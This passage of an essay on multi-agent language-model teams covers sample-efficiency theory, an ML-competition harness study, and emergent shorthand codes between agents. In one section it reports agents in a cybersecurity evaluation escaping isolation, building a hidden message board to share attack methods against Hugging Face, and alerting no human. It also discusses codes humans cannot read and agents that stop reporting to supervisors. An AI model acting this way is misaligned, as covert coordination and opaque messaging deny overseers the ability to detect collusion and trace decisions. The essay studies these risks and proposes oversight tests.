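Su and Wu (2026), in *When Do Multi-Agent Systems Outperform?*, a theoretical paper from February, asked when training several specialised agents takes fewer examples than training one. They divide an answer into K consecutive parts and give each part to its own agent, which sees the original prompt x and everything earlier agents wrote. The team's reward is an average over the parts:

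R = (1/K) Σ rᵢ(x, yᵢ) if the parts are independent

R = (1/K) Σ rᵢ(x, yᵢ, y₁ … yᵢ₋₁) if each part depends on the earlier ones

Here yᵢ is the part that agent i writes and rᵢ is the score for that part.

The number of examples a team needs depends mainly on the hardest part of the task if the parts are independent, but is closer to the sum for all the parts if they depend on each other. Suppose three parts would take 1,000, 2,000 and 5,000 examples to learn. Three agents answering unrelated questions would need roughly 5,000, because every example trains all three at once. A planner, a programmer and a tester depend on each other's work, so they would need closer to 8,000 and would lose much of their advantage over a single agent.

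A designer can score parts of a task separately even when they depend on each other. The team then learns a slightly wrong task, but Su and Wu give conditions under which it still does better, based on the gap between the separate scores and the true reward.

The result is useful for deciding how to divide work, but it assumes that the learner finds the policies that score best on its examples, which the agents in the climbing game failed to do. The result's agents also have separate parameters and take turns, unlike Avalon-M1's. Still, Avalon-M1's scores follow a similar pattern, with gains on research and professional work that divides easily and none on coding, where one agent's edit can break another's.

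### Extra agents in machine-learning engineering

A strong model may gain little from teammates it has not trained with. In *How Much of a Harness Does a Strong Agent Need*, Brilliantov, Hernández-Cano and Abbé (2026) tested this on 14 machine-learning competitions, where an agent gets a dataset and 24 hours to build the best predictor it can. They compared one agent with three larger setups, each using the same model (GLM 5.2) and a single graphics processor. The table gives the percentage of attempts that would have won a medal against human entrants.

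| Setup | The submission the agents chose | The best submission they made |
|---|---|---|
| One agent | 55.7% | 60.4% |
| One agent that can delegate to helpers | 45.2% | 47.0% |
| Three separate agents | 52.4% | 60.7% |
| Three agents that can broadcast messages | 33.3% | 53.0% |

None of the additions gave a significant improvement, and the agents with a broadcast channel did worst. Their 95% interval, 24% to 41%, doesn't overlap with the single agent's, 48% to 63%. The second column shows that these agents made fairly good submissions but lost about 20 points by choosing badly among them, compared with 5 points for the single agent.

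Three agents sharing one processor also have no more computing power than one, and in this kind of task the slow step is often fitting a model, not writing text. The experiment is therefore weak evidence about work that can be done in parallel, but it is a good reason not to expect an improvement from adding a message board to untrained agents. Zarov and colleagues found something similar when they put two other models into their organisation setup. Both did worse than they did alone on 12 of 16 benchmarks, although unfamiliarity with the tools could explain that.

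The best-known large team is OpenAI's group of about 10,000 concurrent agents, which produced the company's proof for the Navier–Stokes problem. OpenAI's researchers moved agents between problems and passed insights from one group to another, and they did not try a run with a single agent, so nobody can say how much the team contributed beyond the computation it used.

### Shorthand under time pressure

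The other question is what happens to the language. *GlossoGen* (Stengel-Eskin, Sander and colleagues, 2026) introduces a platform for studying this in controlled conditions. Its main scenario concerns a sick alien, the Veyru, a cube that gives off sounds and colours. One agent is with the patient and can see its symptoms but knows no Veyru medicine. The other is a doctor who knows the treatments but can't see the patient. The Veyru gets worse while they talk.

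This is the four-door task, except that the agents already share English and are penalized for every word. The sentence "the third door from the left is open" uses eight words to convey two bits. After a few rounds, a single character would be enough.

The agents did develop such codes, although nobody told them to and they had no reason to hide anything. The press report *AI agents can develop languages humans can't understand* (2026) describes an experiment in which an instruction shrank over several rounds from a full English sentence to "@D8fB". The other agent understood it and acted on it. Agents also developed shorthand in another of the platform's scenarios, a game of finding differences.

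Stengel-Eskin and colleagues found that agents invented a new code only when they were under pressure to be efficient, could agree on conventions in a "postmortem" after a round, and ran on strong models. Weaker models didn't invent codes but could learn existing ones, and newcomers picked up a code just from seeing it in use. A mixed team can therefore end up using a code that most of its members couldn't have invented.

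In the section on shared codes, reward slowly changed the agents' weights over thousands of rounds. Language models can instead set up a convention by discussing it, then follow it because it is in their working memory. Drift therefore doesn't require further training and can happen in a deployed team within a single long task.

*When LLMs Develop Languages* (June 2026) describes a more deliberate way to develop compact codes. Its method, CLSR, has language models generate symbolic notations for reasoning and keeps those that give the most correct answers per token. The surviving notations drop most of the narrative and keep symbols for reusable information, such as the value of a variable, the start of a subgoal or a check that has passed. CLSR also chooses a notation for each problem.

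A score per token can favour short notations that often lead to errors, as the efficiency index for channels could. Designers who use such a score should first set a minimum accuracy.

Time pressure alone doesn't seem to be enough to make agents stop using ordinary English with each other. Avalon-M1 trained under a deadline, and its private reasoning became more clipped, with fewer articles such as "the", though not steadily. Yet the messages that Zarov and colleagues quote from late in training are ordinary English. A likely reason is that messages used little of the available time. At 50 tokens per second, a 50-token message takes one second out of a limit of several hours, whereas in the Veyru scenario the agents mostly talk.

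### A new language or encoded English?

It isn't settled whether these codes are new languages or abbreviated English. Suppose the doctor writes "R3" for "press the red side three times". An outsider wouldn't understand the message, but anyone with a short key could translate it word for word.

Stengel-Eskin and colleagues lean towards calling the codes a new language. They report that the codes depart from the models' English habits, are compositional, and are morphologically productive, meaning that agents can combine parts to form new words. These properties don't settle whether the codes are a new language, because encoded English can have them too. For example, if "R3" means "red, three times", agents can form the new word "B2" for "blue, twice" by the same rule.

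The case that the codes are encoded English begins with their origin. *When LLMs Develop Languages* says that its notations build on mathematical symbols and abbreviations the model learned from human text, and it explicitly does not claim that a language emerged independently of humans. GlossoGen's postmortem also supports this view. If the agents use it to agree on conventions in plain English, its transcript explains what the codes mean.

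One way to test this is to give a fresh model only the postmortems, then ask it to translate the later messages and predict what the receiver will do. If it succeeds, the code is a cipher and the postmortems contain its key. If it fails but a newcomer who has watched the code in use succeeds, the agents have developed conventions they never wrote down, which would be much closer to a language in its own right.

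Oversight depends on whether a key to the agents' messages exists and who holds it. Schmidt Sciences' *AI Agents Evolve Their Own Languages* (2026), the researchers' own account of the project, lists three problems that arise when people can't read agents' messages: supervisors can't spot collusion or cheating, they can't trace how the team reached an answer, and a person can't take over from one of the agents. For example, a warehouse manager replacing a failed planning agent would have to understand "@D8fB" immediately.

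Occasional human partners may help keep a team's messages readable. *Shaping Shared Languages* compared artificial vocabularies that developed between two people, between two language models, and between a person and a model. All three kinds worked. Those shaped by models alone differed subtly from those shaped by people, while the mixed pairs developed vocabularies closer to the human ones. The result is only a hint, because the study used a simple game of identifying objects rather than a working team.

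### Messages that nobody asked for

All these experiments gave the agents a channel and a reason to use it, but agents may communicate even when their designers have tried to stop them. In July 2026, OpenAI agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another during a cybersecurity evaluation found a way to create a message board and used it to share methods of attacking Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. None of them alerted a human. According to Schmidt Sciences, the agents also developed shorthands and conventions on the board.

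Leaving out a communication channel doesn't guarantee that a team will be silent, because agents can communicate through any file, database or log that one can write to and another can read. The robot parked at the mouth of an aisle poses the same problem, but language models can leave much more detailed messages. To test whether agents would communicate if they could, an evaluator can deliberately leave such a place open in a sealed environment and record which agents write to it. Avalon-M1's decline in reports to humans also matters here, because a team that communicates freely among itself but stops reporting to its supervisors will look quiet from outside.

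### Tests these codes have and haven't faced

Structure has received the most attention. GlossoGen's findings cover whether codes are compositional and whether newcomers can learn them. The second question corresponds to the test of freezing a sender and training a new receiver. The earlier *Searching for Structure* (2024) gave language models unstructured artificial vocabularies and found that the vocabularies gained some structure as the models learned and used them. This is weaker evidence than success on new combinations of meanings would be.

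There is less evidence that the messages change behaviour. In the Veyru scenario, the agent beside the patient has to rely on the doctor for the treatment, so a success rate well above guessing shows that information got through, as it does with the four doors. Success by Avalon-M1's teams doesn't necessarily show this. The control with eight separate attempts removed hiring and the division of work along with the message board, so it can't show what the messages contributed.

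Zarov and colleagues didn't replace messages in a trained team or retrain a team without the board. Disabling the board would still leave the shared files and readable records, so a proper control would have to block those too. *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models* offers a statistical method, tested on a simple guessing game, for telling a coordinated team from a collection of separate agents. The method uses recorded behaviour, so it can't replace an intervention.

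In a replacement test on language models, the substitute message should be plausible. A capable model may notice and question a random string or a message about a different task, and it would then appear to ignore its teammates when it only had good reason to doubt that message. A better substitute is a message that a teammate wrote at a similar stage of another attempt at the same task. For example, the experimenter could replace "the parser passes all tests" with "the parser still fails on nested lists" and record whether the recipient starts to fix the parser. As a check, a paraphrase of the original message should change the recipient's behavior very little.

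The other obvious gap is cross-play, or whether two groups that formed their codes separately would understand each other at first contact. GlossoGen's newcomers learned a code by watching it in use, so their success doesn't answer this question. If the groups did understand each other, their codes would probably rest on habits that the models share from pretraining, and an outside model could then translate for human supervisors. If they didn't, supervisors would need a separate key for every team, and a new one each time the team changed its conventions.
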